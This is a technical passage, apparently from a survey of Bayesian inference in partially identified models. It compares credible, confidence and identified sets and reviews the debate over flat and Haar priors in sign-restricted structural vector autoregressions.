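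### Is the shape inside the set worth anything?

Gustafson (2010) began to ask, in *Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Models*, whether the ranking a Bayesian adds to the identified set is informative. Gustafson later measured the ranking's value with a log score, the logarithm of the density a rule gives to the true value of the target. A higher score means the rule put more probability near the truth.

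Gustafson compared the limiting posterior with three rules that depend on φ only through the endpoints of the identified set. The best possible rule of this kind averages the limiting posteriors of all the φ that share those endpoints, weighted by the prior. Another cuts off the marginal prior of θ at the endpoints, and the last is uniform between them. He drew 10,000 full sets of parameters from the prior. For each draw, he assumed unlimited data, so that φ is known, and recorded the logarithm of the density that the limiting posterior and each rule gave at the true θ. He then averaged the results.

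He ran the comparison for the compliance trial and for a gene-environment study of how much an exposure raises the risk of a disease among carriers of a gene variant. The researchers in that study have data on disease and genotype but not on individual exposure. They know how common the exposure is, and they assume that it is independent of genotype and that unexposed people face the same risk with or without the variant. This leaves three unknown risks and two observed frequencies.

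| Rule | Average log score, compliance trial | Average log score, gene study |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting posterior | 0.613 | 0.268 |
| Best rule using only the endpoints | 0.589 | 0.265 |
| Uniform between the endpoints | 0.501 | 0.076 |
| Marginal prior cut off at the endpoints | 0.448 | 0.111 |

In the compliance trial, the limiting posterior beats the best endpoint rule by about 0.024, so its density at the truth is typically 2.4% higher. In the gene study the gain is only 0.003. φ therefore carries some information beyond the endpoints, but not much. Using the prior properly matters more, since the best endpoint rule beats the truncated prior by 0.14 and the uniform rule by 0.09 in the compliance trial.

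The truncated prior does worse than the uniform rule there, even though it uses the investigator's own beliefs, because it uses the marginal prior for the treatment effect instead of the conditional one. The marginal prior favours values near zero, so truncation tilts the density towards whichever end of the set is closer to zero, whereas the correct conditional prior is symmetric about the middle of the set.

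An obvious objection is that the prior is used twice, to compute the posterior and to generate the true values. No rule can have a better expected score than the posterior under that arrangement, so only the size of its advantage was uncertain beforehand. Gustafson acknowledges this. In the gene study, that advantage depends on the prior. If the prior for each of the three risks is uniform, the limiting posterior is uniform between the endpoints for every φ, and its shape gives no advantage. The scores in the table come from a prior that favours mid-range risks.

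Gustafson responded by drawing the true values from a distribution other than the investigator's prior. In the compliance trial, that prior made each of the three groups a third of the population on average, but the simulated populations had far fewer never-takers and always-takers. The limiting posterior still outperformed the uniform rule, even when these two groups each averaged only about 8% of the population.

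The shares of the groups belong to φ, so a large trial reveals them whatever the investigator believed. But the simulations kept η₁ and η₂ independent and uniform, so the investigator's conditional prior was still correct. In a population with 20% never-takers and 20% always-takers, that prior makes the limiting posterior a triangle. If η₁ and η₂ really are independent and uniform, the triangle beats the uniform rule by 0.19 on average. If η₂ = 1 − η₁, it loses by 0.31. The trial data would look the same in both cases, so the triangular shape is useful only if the investigator has good reasons for the conditional prior.

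### Disagreement that more data cannot settle

Two analysts with different conditional priors at φ₀ have different limiting posteriors, so they will still disagree however much data they share. The familiar view that people who start with different beliefs will eventually agree does not apply here, because it assumes identification. The statistician Leonard Savage stated that view in 1954 for people who see the same informative evidence and have not ruled out the truth.

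Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, study two people who watch an endless series of signals, each a or b, to learn whether the state of the world is A or B. Neither is certain how often signal a occurs in either state, but both learn its long-run frequency. Each person's final odds on A are their initial odds multiplied by the density they had given this frequency under A, divided by the density they had given it under B. Suppose both start with even odds. If one thought the observed frequency four times as likely under A as under B, and the other thought it only two thirds as likely, their final probabilities of A are 80% and 40%, even though they make the same predictions about future signals.

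Two people can disagree substantially in the long run even if both are nearly sure how the signals work. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, for any model in which the signals identify the state, adding a vanishingly small doubt about the signal frequencies can be enough to cause this. Each person is then almost certain of learning the truth, and almost certain that the other will end up with noticeably different beliefs. In their main example, whether a small doubt has this effect depends on the tails of the distributions that describe it. The disagreement persists if the tails are polynomial, and so shrink slowly, but not if they are normal or exponential.

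Shared evidence can even push people's beliefs further apart. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) gives an example in which two people hold beliefs about whether the best economic policy is liberal or conservative, and likewise for the best immigration policy. They then learn that the best policies are either both liberal or both conservative, but not which.

| Best policies (economic, immigration) | First person before | First person after | Second person before | Second person after |
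|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal, liberal | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Liberal, conservative | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Conservative, liberal | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Conservative, conservative | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |

On each issue, the first person's probability that the liberal policy is best rises from 5/8 to 3/4, while the second person's falls from 3/8 to 1/4. The identified set now has two members. The first person's odds between them have been 3 to 1 from the start, and the second person's 1 to 3. Further signals of the same kind don't change these odds. Danenberg shows that such lasting divergence requires partial identification, and that with two issues and two positions on each, the evidence has to link the issues in exactly this way. The two people can also move only so far apart. For instance, both have become more confident that the conservative policy is best on both issues.

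Loh and Phelan (2019) obtain a more extreme result in *Dimensionality and Disagreement*, but their learners are not fully Bayesian. Two hidden processes each have a high or a low rate of success, and the learner sees only whether there were zero, one or two successes in total in each period. The learner stores one probability for each process instead of a joint distribution over the four combinations of rates, and multiplies the two as if they were independent whenever new data arrive. Loh and Phelan call this bounded rationality, since a joint distribution over many variables would be hard to remember.

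Suppose the two processes have the same possible success rates, and one process's true rate is high while the other's is low. The data cannot show which is which. Loh and Phelan prove that a learner becomes certain that the high rate belongs to whichever process they initially thought more likely to have it, even if it is the wrong one. After a period with one success, the learner attributes the success to the process they favour and the failure to the other, then uses these revised beliefs to interpret the next such period.

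A full Bayesian would remain uncertain. If the prior probabilities that the first and second rates are high are independent and equal to 0.6 and 0.5, the prior odds between "first high, second low" and "first low, second high" are 0.30 to 0.20. The data rule out the other two combinations but do not change these odds, so the Bayesian ends with a probability of 0.6 that the first process is the high one. The learner with separate beliefs goes from 0.6 to 1 on the same evidence.

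Learners of this kind can go wrong even when the data identify the truth. Loh and Phelan prove that beliefs that start close enough to a false combination can converge to it if it fits the data better than any alternative that differs in only one component. In an earlier version of the paper, Loh and Phelan (2017) calculated that for about 27% of all combinations of success rates, learners can converge to the wrong answer from some starting beliefs. For about 8%, this can happen from any starting beliefs that rank the two processes the wrong way round. A full Bayesian would learn the truth wherever the competing combinations predict different frequencies, so the error in those cases comes from what the learner fails to remember.

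## Credible sets, confidence sets and identified sets

A credible set for a partially identified target does not shrink to a point as the sample grows, because the target's limiting posterior has positive width. A confidence set does not shrink to a point either, but the two converge to different sets. In the interval model, the credible set ends up inside the estimated identified set, while the confidence set extends beyond it.

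### Three intervals from one sample

Moon and Schorfheide illustrate the difference with 500 observations whose average φ̂ is 0. The noise is standard normal and the conditional prior is uniform, as before, and λ = 1. The standard error of φ̂ is s = 1/√500, or about 0.045. Substituting φ̂ for φ gives the estimated identified set, [0, 1].

In large samples the posterior of θ is close to the conditional prior at φ̂. The distribution function of that prior at a point ξ inside the interval is (ξ − φ̂)/λ, which here is simply ξ. Cutting 5% from each end leaves a 90% credible set of [0.05, 0.95]. At n = 500 the posterior density still has sloping sides, so the exact answer differs slightly. With a flat prior for φ, the posterior of θ is that of a normal variable with standard deviation s plus a uniform one, and near the lower end

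P(θ < x | data) = xΨ(x/s) + sψ(x/s)

where Ψ is again the standard normal distribution function and ψ is its density. This probability is 5% at x = 0.047, so by symmetry the exact 90% credible set is [0.047, 0.953].

For the confidence set, start from the values of φ that are compatible with a given θ, which run from θ − 1 to θ. If φ̂ falls in that range, θ fits the data as well as any value could. If not, θ still goes into the set as long as φ̂ is within k standard errors of the range. The result is

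[φ̂ − ks, φ̂ + 1 + ks]

and k has to be large enough for 90% coverage in the worst case. The worst case is a target at one end of its identified set, say θ = φ. The interval then misses if φ̂ is more than k standard errors too high. (A miss on the other side would take an error of more than 22 standard errors.) A standard normal variable exceeds 1.28 with probability 10%, so k = 1.28 and the confidence set is [−0.057, 1.057]. If λ were zero, errors on both sides would matter and k would have to be 1.645.

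| Set | Interval | Posterior probability | Coverage if the target is at an end of its identified set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% credible set | [0.047, 0.953] | 90% | 15% |
| Estimated identified set | [0, 1] | 96.4% | 50% |
| 90% confidence set | [−0.057, 1.057] | 99.6% | 90% |

This nesting also holds beyond intervals. In the supplement to their published paper, Moon and Schorfheide compare the highest-posterior-density credible set with the confidence set under general conditions. The posterior probability of any part of the credible set outside the confidence set tends to zero. The part of the confidence set outside a 90% credible set has a posterior probability of at least 10% in the limit.

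### Why the confidence set must reach further

Moon and Schorfheide explain the difference with their Theorem 2. They build confidence sets from the likelihood, so a confidence set includes a value of the target if some φ compatible with that value fits the data nearly as well as φ̂ does. Every value in the estimated identified set is compatible with φ̂ itself, so the confidence set always includes it.

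If the confidence set were just the estimated identified set, it would cover the true θ exactly when φ̂ was compatible with θ. In the interval model, when the true θ is at the lower end of the identified set, θ = φ, the compatible values of φ̂ run from φ − 1 to φ. The estimate is as likely to fall above φ as below it, so coverage would be 50%. Any likelihood-based set with higher guaranteed coverage therefore has to be larger than the estimated identified set.

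With more parameters, the argument uses a convex cone, such as a half-plane or a wedge. Let φ lie on the boundary of the values compatible with θ. The theorem requires that the compatible values around φ fit inside the cone at the scale of the estimation errors, which is of order 1/√n. If a normally distributed error lands in the cone with a probability no higher than the required coverage, the confidence set must extend beyond the estimated identified set. At a right-angled corner, with two independent errors of equal variance, that probability is 25%.

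The confidence set is larger because its coverage has to hold for every θ in the identified set, not because it uses no distribution over that set. Moon and Schorfheide built a confidence set from a likelihood averaged over η with the same uniform weights that the Bayesian uses, and in large samples its endpoints are the same as before. At n = 500, the 90% confidence set contains the points where the posterior density is at least 10% of its maximum, while the credible set stops where the density has fallen to 85%.

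The theorem does not apply to every confidence set. Kline and Tamer (2016), in *Bayesian inference in a class of partially identified models*, mention a procedure that reports the whole parameter space with probability 90% and the empty set otherwise. Its coverage is exactly 90%, but it is useless in practice.

There is also an exception for the whole parameter vector. Moon and Schorfheide consider the pair (θ, η) in the interval model, where η = θ − φ. They look at sets of pairs for which θ − η is within k standard errors of φ̂ and η lies in a central part of its range. If that part leaves out a share t of the range, the posterior probability of the set is approximately

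(1 − t)(2Ψ(k) − 1)

With n = 500, a set can contain 90% probability if it keeps the full range of η and uses k = 1.645, which gives an area of 0.147, or if it leaves out 5% of the range and uses k = 1.94, which gives an area of 0.165. Among sets of this form, keeping the full range always gives the smallest area, because the tails of the normal distribution add a lot of area for little probability.

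The smallest credible set is therefore a band that contains the whole estimated identified set, which for the pair is a line segment. This band is also a 90% confidence set, because it contains the true pair whenever φ̂ is within 1.645 standard errors of φ, whatever η is. Larger 90% credible sets for the pair can leave out the ends of the range of η, in which case they do not have this guarantee.

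### Coverage in the limit

For θ alone, the coverage of a credible set depends on where the target lies. The table gives the coverage of the exact 90% credible set in the interval model when φ = 0.

| True θ | n = 500 | n = 5,000 | n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 28% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.06 | 62% | 76% | 99% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

As n grows, the credible set approaches [0.05, 0.95]. It therefore misses a true value of 0.02 for ever, even though 0.02 is compatible with everything the data could reveal. Gustafson makes the general point that a limiting credible set either contains the truth or does not, so its coverage is 100% or 0%. (A target exactly on the edge of the limiting set is a borderline case.)

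Averaged over the prior, however, a 95% credible set still has exactly 95% coverage. To prove this, let C(data) be the credible set and draw the parameters from the prior, then the data from the model. Conditioning on the data first gives

P(θ ∈ C(data)) = E[ P(θ ∈ C(data) | data) ] = 0.95

because a 95% credible set has posterior probability 0.95 for every data set. Conditioning on the parameters first gives

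P(θ ∈ C(data)) = E[ P(θ ∈ C(data) | φ, η) ]

and the probability inside the expectation is the coverage at (φ, η). Both lines calculate the same probability, so the average coverage is 0.95. The proof uses neither a large sample nor identification. In the limit, where coverage is all or nothing, it implies that the parameter values for which the set fails have a prior probability of 5%.

Gustafson then asks where in the parameter space those failures lie. One might expect them where the truth is unlike anything the investigator believed beforehand. For the identified part of the parameter, Gustafson proves that this is wrong. Let q be any quantity that φ determines. Then, for every value q₀ that the prior allows,

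P(limiting set misses θ | q = q₀) = 0.05

The proof uses a second analyst who knew from the start that q = q₀ and conditioned the prior on it. Both analysts learn φ, and hence q, from unlimited data, so they end up with the same credible set for any parameter values with q = q₀. By the calibration result, the second analyst's set misses with probability 5% under the prior conditioned on q = q₀, and so does the first analyst's, because the two sets are the same at all those parameter values.

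A poor prior for φ therefore does no lasting harm. If the conditional prior is right, an investigator who expected few never-takers in a trial and finds many is no more likely to miss the average effect. However, the theorem fixes only the share of misses at each value of q, not which values of the unidentified coordinate cause them.

### Where the misses fall

For the trial with imperfect compliance, Gustafson derives the limiting 95% credible set from the same uniform priors on the two unobserved averages, η₁ for never-takers and η₂ for always-takers. The credible set is always centred in the identified set, but the fraction it covers depends on the relative sizes of the two groups. It covers the middle 78% of the identified set if the groups are equally large, and the middle 95% if one group is absent.

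When Gustafson drew parameters from the prior, the misses had one of the two averages high and the other low. But many draws with equally extreme averages were covered, so the values of η₁ and η₂ alone do not determine whether the set fails. The two populations compared earlier, whose identified sets both run from 0.3 to 0.7, show why:

| | 35% never-takers, 5% always-takers | 25% never-takers, 15% always-takers |
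|---|---|---|
| Limiting 95% credible set | 0.330 to 0.670 | 0.343 to 0.657 |
| Effect if η₁ = 0.9 and η₂ = 0.1 | 0.66, covered | 0.66, missed |
| Effect if η₁ = 0.99 and η₂ = 0.3 | 0.68, missed | 0.65, covered |

In the first population there are few always-takers, so a miss depends mostly on η₁. In the second, it depends on both averages, η₁ and η₂. For any fixed ratio between the groups, the missed combinations of η₁ and η₂ form two regions of equal area in opposite corners of the unit square. Their shape changes with the ratio, but together they always cover 5% of the square, as the theorem requires. The size of the treatment effect did not predict misses well. Many misses had effects near the middle of the prior distribution, and many extreme effects were covered.

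Gustafson's other example is the single imperfect test with lower bounds on its sensitivity and specificity. Here misses can occur when one of the two accuracies is high and the other is low. For a given rate of positive tests, low sensitivity and high specificity both imply a higher prevalence, so together they push the true prevalence towards the upper end of the identified set, while high sensitivity and low specificity push it towards the lower end. How extreme a combination must be to cause a miss depends on the rate of positive tests, which is identified.

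Gustafson also calculated coverage in finite samples, assuming a sensitivity of at least 70%, a specificity of at least 90% and a positive rate of 25%. These assumptions allow any prevalence from 16.7% to 35.7%. He chose five pairs of true sensitivity and specificity, which correspond to prevalences of 28.6%, 30.0%, 31.4%, 32.9% and 34.3%. As the sample grows, the coverage of the 90% credible interval tends to 100% for the first three and to zero for the last two. He notes that the decline to zero is slow in practice, so a simulation with a moderate sample could make the interval look safer than it is.

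### Belief or guarantee

A credible set shows where the target probably is, given the data and the prior. A confidence set is built to cover the target with at least the stated probability, even when the truth is least favourable. Moon and Schorfheide connect these aims to two ways of making decisions. A Bayesian chooses the action with the smallest expected loss under the posterior. A minimax decision-maker chooses the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss, and needs to know which values remain possible.

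Suppose unlimited data have established φ = 0 in the interval model, and an action gains 1 if θ is above 0.05 and loses 10 otherwise. With a uniform conditional prior, the expected gain is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, so a Bayesian takes the action. A minimax decision-maker declines because the data do not rule out values of θ between 0 and 0.05, where the action loses 10.

Both approaches have drawbacks. The confidence set needs extra length to guarantee coverage at the ends of the identified set, and it covers a target in the middle almost every time. It can also be hard to construct. If λ is unknown and may be zero, an investigator who always uses k = 1.28 may get only 80% coverage instead of 90%. Frequentists working on these models therefore put much effort into uniform validity, meaning coverage that holds at a given large sample size for all parameter values at once.

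The Bayesian has to defend the conditional prior. In the survey with missing answers, a uniform conditional prior and an unlimited number of respondents would give a 90% credible set of 0.51 to 0.69 for the share who would say yes. If the question is embarrassing and the people who do not reply would all say no, the true share is 0.5. The credible set misses it, and so will the credible sets in other surveys where people behave the same way. The 90% figure is an average over surveys in which the position of the truth varies as the prior describes, so it does not apply to these surveys.

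Liao and Jiang still see an advantage in the Bayesian approach. The simulations in *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* (2010) indicate that the posterior gives more information about the true value inside the identified set, "with a proper choice of the prior". As in the compliance trial, the advantage depends mostly on that choice.

### A posterior for the identified set itself

One can avoid choosing a prior for θ given φ by inferring the identified set instead of θ. The set is a function of φ, so unlimited data determine it exactly, though they do not determine θ. Kline and Tamer start from a posterior for φ and compute the identified set for each draw, which gives a posterior distribution over sets.

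One can use these draws to calculate the probability that a particular value belongs to the identified set, or that every value in the set has some property. In a model of choice, for instance, an economist can calculate the probability that every utility function compatible with the behaviour gives a certain variable a positive effect. This is the share of draws in which every utility function in the set does so. Kline and Tamer prove that, under regularity conditions, the probability of a true statement about the set tends to one and that of a false statement tends to zero, although statements on the boundary are more complicated.

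In the interval model with φ̂ = 0, the probability that 0.02 belongs to the identified set is P(φ ≤ 0.02 | data), which is 67% at n = 500, 92% at n = 5,000 and practically 100% at n = 50,000. Yet the credible set for θ excludes 0.02 more firmly as the sample grows. These results are consistent because a value could have generated the data even if θ is unlikely to be near it.

Kline and Tamer also consider the set of all values that have at least a 10% posterior probability of belonging to the identified set. In the interval model at n = 500, this is [−0.057, 1.057], the same as the 90% confidence set. The confidence set therefore has a Bayesian interpretation, but it concerns which values belong to the identified set, not where θ probably is. This interpretation fails near point identification. If λ were 0.005, Kline and Tamer's set would be empty, because no value would have more than a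 4.5% posterior probability of belonging to the identified set.

A credible set for the identified set must contain the whole identified set with the stated probability. In the interval model, [−c, 1 + c] contains [φ, φ + 1] exactly when φ is between −c and c. For 90% probability, c must be 1.645 standard errors, which gives [−0.074, 1.074]. This is wider than the confidence set for θ because it must include both ends of the identified set at once. It is also a 90% confidence set for the identified set, because the estimate varies around φ in repeated samples in the same way that φ varies around the estimate under the posterior.

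Kline and Tamer give conditions for this agreement in large samples. It holds, for example, if the ends of the identified set are smooth functions of φ and the estimated interval is widened equally on both sides. It can fail if one of these functions has a kink at the true φ, as when the lower end is the larger of two quantities that happen to be equal there. Their result applies to each true φ separately, so coverage can still be poor in a finite sample if the true φ is close to a kink.

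Liao and Simoni (2013), in *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function*, find an inner and an outer set such that, with 90% posterior probability, the identified set contains the inner set and lies within the outer one. In the interval model these are [0.074, 0.926] and [−0.074, 1.074]. For closed convex sets in several dimensions, they use the support function, which measures how far the set extends in each direction. They prove that the pair of sets has the correct frequentist coverage in large samples. Their method puts a nonparametric prior on the distribution of the data, so it also applies when economic theory provides only inequalities between averages and no full likelihood.

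Moon and Schorfheide describe a simpler construction, which starts with a credible set for φ that is also a confidence set and takes the union of the identified sets for every φ in it. The union contains the true identified set whenever the starting set contains the true φ, so it has at least the stated probability both as a credible set and as a confidence set. In the interval model it again gives [−0.074, 1.074].

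Kline and Tamer warn that such unions are usually larger than necessary. Suppose two independent samples estimate the lower and upper ends of an interval with equal standard errors. The smallest 90% credible region for the two ends is a disc of radius 2.15 standard errors, so the union extends 2.15 standard errors beyond each estimated end. This interval contains the identified set with probability of about 97%. Extending it by 1.63 standard errors on each side would be enough for 90%.

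These methods all require φ, or at least the part of it that determines the identified set, to have finitely many components. Tamer and Walker (2026) remove this restriction for discrete choices, where φ is a function giving the probability of each response for every value of the covariates, such as price or income. Earlier applications often sorted continuous covariates into a few bins, which can discard information and enlarge the identified set. Tamer and Walker instead put a prior on the whole function, based on Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. They draw the function's values at the observed covariates from the posterior and compute an identified set from each draw. Under their conditions, the posterior concentrates around the true identified set.

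The identified set can also be empty in some draws, meaning that no parameter value satisfies all the model's restrictions. A high posterior probability of an empty set is evidence that the model is wrong, and Tamer and Walker prove that this check detects an empty identified set in large samples. They also offer a substitute, the set of parameter values that violate the restrictions least, but take no position on whether researchers should report it. Passing the check is weaker evidence that the model is right, because a wrong model can also have a nonempty identified set, as Kline and Tamer point out.

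## Why flat priors are not neutral

An analyst who wants a posterior for the target itself, and not only for its identified set, has to choose a conditional prior. A prior that is flat on one scale slopes on another, so a flat prior is not neutral between values. The choice of scale hardly matters in an identified model, because enough data outweigh either prior. But data never revise the conditional prior along an unidentified direction, so the choice of scale there affects the posterior however much data the analyst collects.

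### The same choices on two scales

Take again the person who chooses repeatedly between options worth r₁ and r₂. The probability of picking the first, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) with d = r₁ − r₂, can also be written as

e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

The weights w₁ = e^r₁ and w₂ = e^r₂ describe the person's behaviour as naturally as r₁ and r₂ do, so an analyst could reasonably put a flat prior on either pair.

Suppose r₁ and r₂ both lie between −1 and 1, and a very long record of choices has established that their difference, d = r₁ − r₂, is 1. Then r₂ = r₁ − 1, and r₁ can be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the prior is flat on r₁ and r₂, r₁ is uniform over that range, with mean 0.5.

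If the prior is flat on the weights instead, we have to convert it to the scale of r. The change of variables multiplies the density by dw/dr = eʳ for each option, so

p(r₁, r₂) ∝ e^(r₁ + r₂)

Where d = 1, the exponent is 2r₁ − 1. The density of r₁ is therefore proportional to e^(2r₁) between 0 and 1, and its mean is

(e² + 1) / (2(e² − 1)) ≈ 0.66

The probability that r₁ exceeds 0.5 is 50% under the first prior and 73% under the second. These probabilities do not depend on the sample size. The two priors also imply different beliefs about d, but the observed choices have already removed that difference.

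### An angle that the data cannot see

Macroeconomists have argued for a decade about a flat prior of this kind. They use it in structural vector autoregressions, which estimate how events such as an unexpected rise in interest rates affect the economy. The model first forecasts several series, such as output, prices and interest rates, from their own past. It then treats the forecast errors u as mixtures of unrelated shocks ε, each with variance one:

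u = Lε

The entry of L in row i and column j is the immediate effect of shock j on variable i. The data reveal the covariance matrix of the forecast errors, Σ = LLᵀ, but not L itself. If Q is an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection with QQᵀ = I, then LQ gives the same covariance matrix as L:

(LQ)(LQ)ᵀ = LQQᵀLᵀ = LLᵀ

So φ consists of the forecasting coefficients and Σ, and Q is the unidentified coordinate η. The target is usually an impulse response, the effect of one shock on one variable after a given time.

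Many researchers narrow the possibilities by assuming only the signs of some effects. A demand shock, for example, should raise both price and quantity, and a supply shock should raise quantity but lower price. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (Read and Zhu, 2026) describes the standard computation. For each draw of φ, the researcher fills a square matrix with independent normal random numbers, converts it to an orthogonal matrix, and keeps that matrix if the resulting effects have the assumed signs. Before the sign check, these orthogonal matrices follow the Haar distribution, the uniform distribution over orthogonal matrices.

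With two variables, Q comes down to an angle θ and a possible reflection. The effect of the first shock on the first variable is then σ cos θ, where σ is the standard deviation of that variable's forecast error. A uniform angle does not give a uniform effect, because a cosine changes slowly near its extremes. Turning the angle from 0° to 26° lowers the cosine only from 1 to 0.9, but turning it from 84° to 90° is enough to take it from 0.1 to 0. The density of an effect x is

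p(x | σ) = 1 / (π√(σ² − x²))

which is lowest at zero and rises without limit towards −σ and σ. The effect has a 29% chance of being larger than 0.9σ in absolute value, and a 6% chance of being smaller than 0.1σ.

The prior's shape depends on the number of variables. With n variables, the effect is σ times one coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere in n dimensions, and its density is proportional to (1 − x²/σ²)^((n−3)/2). This density is flat with three variables. With six, the chance that the effect exceeds 0.9σ in magnitude falls to 0.6%, and the chance that it is below 0.1σ in magnitude rises to 17%. Adding three series to a two-variable or three-variable model therefore changes the prior for the same effect, even though the researcher has learned nothing about it.

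### Flat for one effect or for all of them

Baumeister and Hamilton (2015) made this prior controversial in *Sign Restrictions, Structural Vector Autoregressions, and Useful Prior Information*. They objected that researchers who use the conventional method rely on prior information while pretending that it "has no effect on the reported conclusions". They proposed openly stating priors about quantities economists have views on, such as the elasticities of supply and demand.

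In reply, Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Waggoner (2022), in *Uniform Priors for Impulse Responses*, defend the uniform prior for researchers who care about all the effects jointly. In the two-variable model, the vector of four immediate effects lies on one of two circles in four-dimensional space, and a uniform angle gives arcs of equal length equal probability. They prove that, for any number of variables, the Haar prior is the only one that is uniform in this sense over the identified set of the whole vector of impulse responses. Under this prior, only the sign restrictions distinguish between vectors that fit the data equally well.

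They also agree with Baumeister and Hamilton that no prior can make every individual effect uniform. With two variables, the first variable's responses to the two shocks are σ cos θ and σ sin θ, and their squares always add up to σ². If both responses were uniform between −σ and σ, each square would average σ²/3, so the sum would average 2σ²/3 instead of σ². Making the first response uniform moves the second further from uniform, raising its chance of exceeding 0.9σ in absolute value from 29% to 44%.

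The result justifies the Haar prior only if the prior should be uniform over impulse responses. Arias and colleagues show that a uniform joint prior over other quantities, such as elasticities and the sizes of shocks, can require a non-uniform prior over Q. An elasticity is a ratio of two effects. If the two forecast errors are uncorrelated and have equal variances, a uniform angle gives this ratio a Cauchy distribution, with 6% of its probability outside the range −10 to 10. Choosing whether the prior should be uniform over effects or over their ratios is therefore the same kind of choice as the earlier one between r and eʳ.

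### Whether to judge the prior with φ held fixed

A different defence concerns how critics display the prior. Inoue and Kilian (2025), in *The Conventional Impulse Response Prior in VAR Models with Sign Restrictions*, point out that the critics' examples fix φ at particular values, although no researcher knows φ beforehand. They propose averaging over the prior for φ as well, simulating the resulting prior for each impulse response, and publishing it so that readers can judge it. They find no patently unreasonable priors in the applications they examine. In their earlier paper, *The role of the prior in estimating VAR models with sign restrictions*, they also argue that Baumeister and Hamilton's own method can imply highly implausible priors for impulse responses.

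Publishing the prior is good advice, but averaging the prior over σ can hide the part that the data never update. Suppose σ has prior density σe^(−σ²/2) and the angle θ is uniform. The effect, σ cos θ, then has a standard normal prior, which few economists would find objectionable. Once the data establish that σ = 1, the posterior is a U-shaped density between −1 and 1. Zero goes from being the most plausible effect to the least plausible, even though the data contain no information about the angle.

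The newest exchange concerns a three-variable model of the American economy that Baumeister and Hamilton (2018) estimated without any sign restrictions. They found that output was more likely to rise than to fall after a surprise increase in interest rates, and attributed this to the implicit prior over Q. In *Inference Based on Scale, Label, and Economic Restrictions*, Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Waggoner (2026) instead attribute it to the scaling of the shock combined with a positive correlation between the forecast errors for output and the interest rate. Scaling the shock so that it raises the interest rate by a quarter of a point also fixes its sign. When they set the correlation to zero, the distribution of the output effect became symmetric around zero.

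Their explanation is correct as far as it goes. Under the Haar prior, if ρ is the correlation between the two forecast errors, the probability that a shock which raises the interest rate also raises output at once is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

This probability is 50% if ρ = 0 and about 60% if ρ = 0.3. The formula depends on Q being uniform. Without further restrictions, shocks that raise output and shocks that lower it both fit the data, and another prior over Q could give a probability of 40% for the same correlation. Under the uniform prior, the sign of the correlation determines whether the probability is above or below 50%, but the data alone do not imply the 60% figure.

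### How much the prior matters in practice

All sides accept that the prior determines how probability is spread within the identified set. They disagree about how often this affects an economic conclusion. In *When Is the Use of Gaussian-inverse Wishart-Haar Priors Appropriate?* (2024), Inoue and Kilian argue that critics have overstated the problem, because the prior can have little effect when the identified set is narrow. They use a model of price and quantity in which both forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the range of possible effects of a demand shock on quantity and the limiting median under two flat priors.

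| Correlation of forecast errors | Identified set | Median, flat on the angle | Median, flat on the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0 to 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| −0.999 | 0 to 0.045 | 0.022 | 0.022 |

Demand shocks move price and quantity in the same direction. If the forecast errors nearly always have opposite signs, demand shocks must be unimportant, and both priors give nearly the same answer. The width of the identified set therefore depends on the data as well as on the assumptions, so Inoue and Kilian recommend checking each application separately. They use the maximum error, which is the distance from the posterior mean to the farther end of the estimated identified set. The next table gives effects in per cent, and those from the monetary models are responses to a quarter-point rise in interest rates.

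| Model and effect | Width of identified set | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|
| Small monetary model, output gap, no restrictions | 0.964 | 0.487 |
| Same, with signs of immediate effects | Less than half as wide | 0.283 |
| Same, with signs of policy shocks in six quarters as well | 0.089 | 0.059 |
| Larger monetary model, output after 1 to 5 years | 0.597 to 0.660 | 0.338 to 0.363 |
| Same, with restrictions on historical episodes | 0.210 to 0.263 | 0.106 to 0.156 |
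| Gasoline price shock, immediate effect on inflation | 0.039 | 0.023 |

The larger monetary model is Harald Uhlig's well-known model from 2005. It restricts the responses of interest rates, prices and bank reserves but not the response of output. The probability that output is lower two years after a tightening could be anything from 0 to 100%, depending on the prior over Q. With the historical restrictions, it is at least 69% under any such prior.

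These results support the critics when a model is loosely restricted and the defenders when it is tightly restricted. But the extra restrictions are assumptions too, and Inoue and Kilian take no position on whether those in their small monetary model are right. A narrow identified set can also leave the sign of an effect undetermined. In a stylised example, Inoue and Kilian place the estimated ends of the set at −0.05 and 0.05. The posterior probability of a positive value can then be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.81 with 100 observations, and from 0 to 1 with unlimited data. An error of 0.1 may be negligible if only the size of the effect matters, but a policymaker who needs to know its direction cannot learn it from this set.

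Other recent applications also give mixed results. Read and Zhu revisit a model of the oil market with many restrictions on signs, elasticities and historical episodes, and find its conclusions broadly robust to the prior over Q. In *Projection Inference for Set-Identified SVARs* (2025), Gafarov, Meier and Montiel Olea study how a demand shock affects American employment after five years. The largest plausible effect is 4% under Baumeister and Hamilton's prior and 2% under the conventional one, while a method that uses no prior for Q gives an upper limit of about 2.5%. A prior over Q alone cannot move an effect outside the identified set, so the 4% probably also reflects different priors for φ, whose influence more data would remove.

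### Priors that do not integrate to one

The Haar prior is a proper probability distribution because the set of orthogonal matrices is bounded. A flat density over the whole real line is improper because the area under it is infinite. Such a prior often does no harm in an identified direction, where the likelihood falls away on both sides and keeps the area under the posterior finite. Arias and colleagues also consider a flat prior over impulse responses of any size. This prior is improper, but with enough observations the posterior is proper, because the data constrain φ and the distribution over Q has a finite total.

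The two-option choice has no such protection. Let the prior be flat for all real r₁ and r₂, and change to the difference d and the average m. The Jacobian is one, so the prior is flat on d and m too. If the person picks the first option k times out of n, then

p(d, m | data) ∝ (1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ))ᵏ (1/(1 + eᵈ))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

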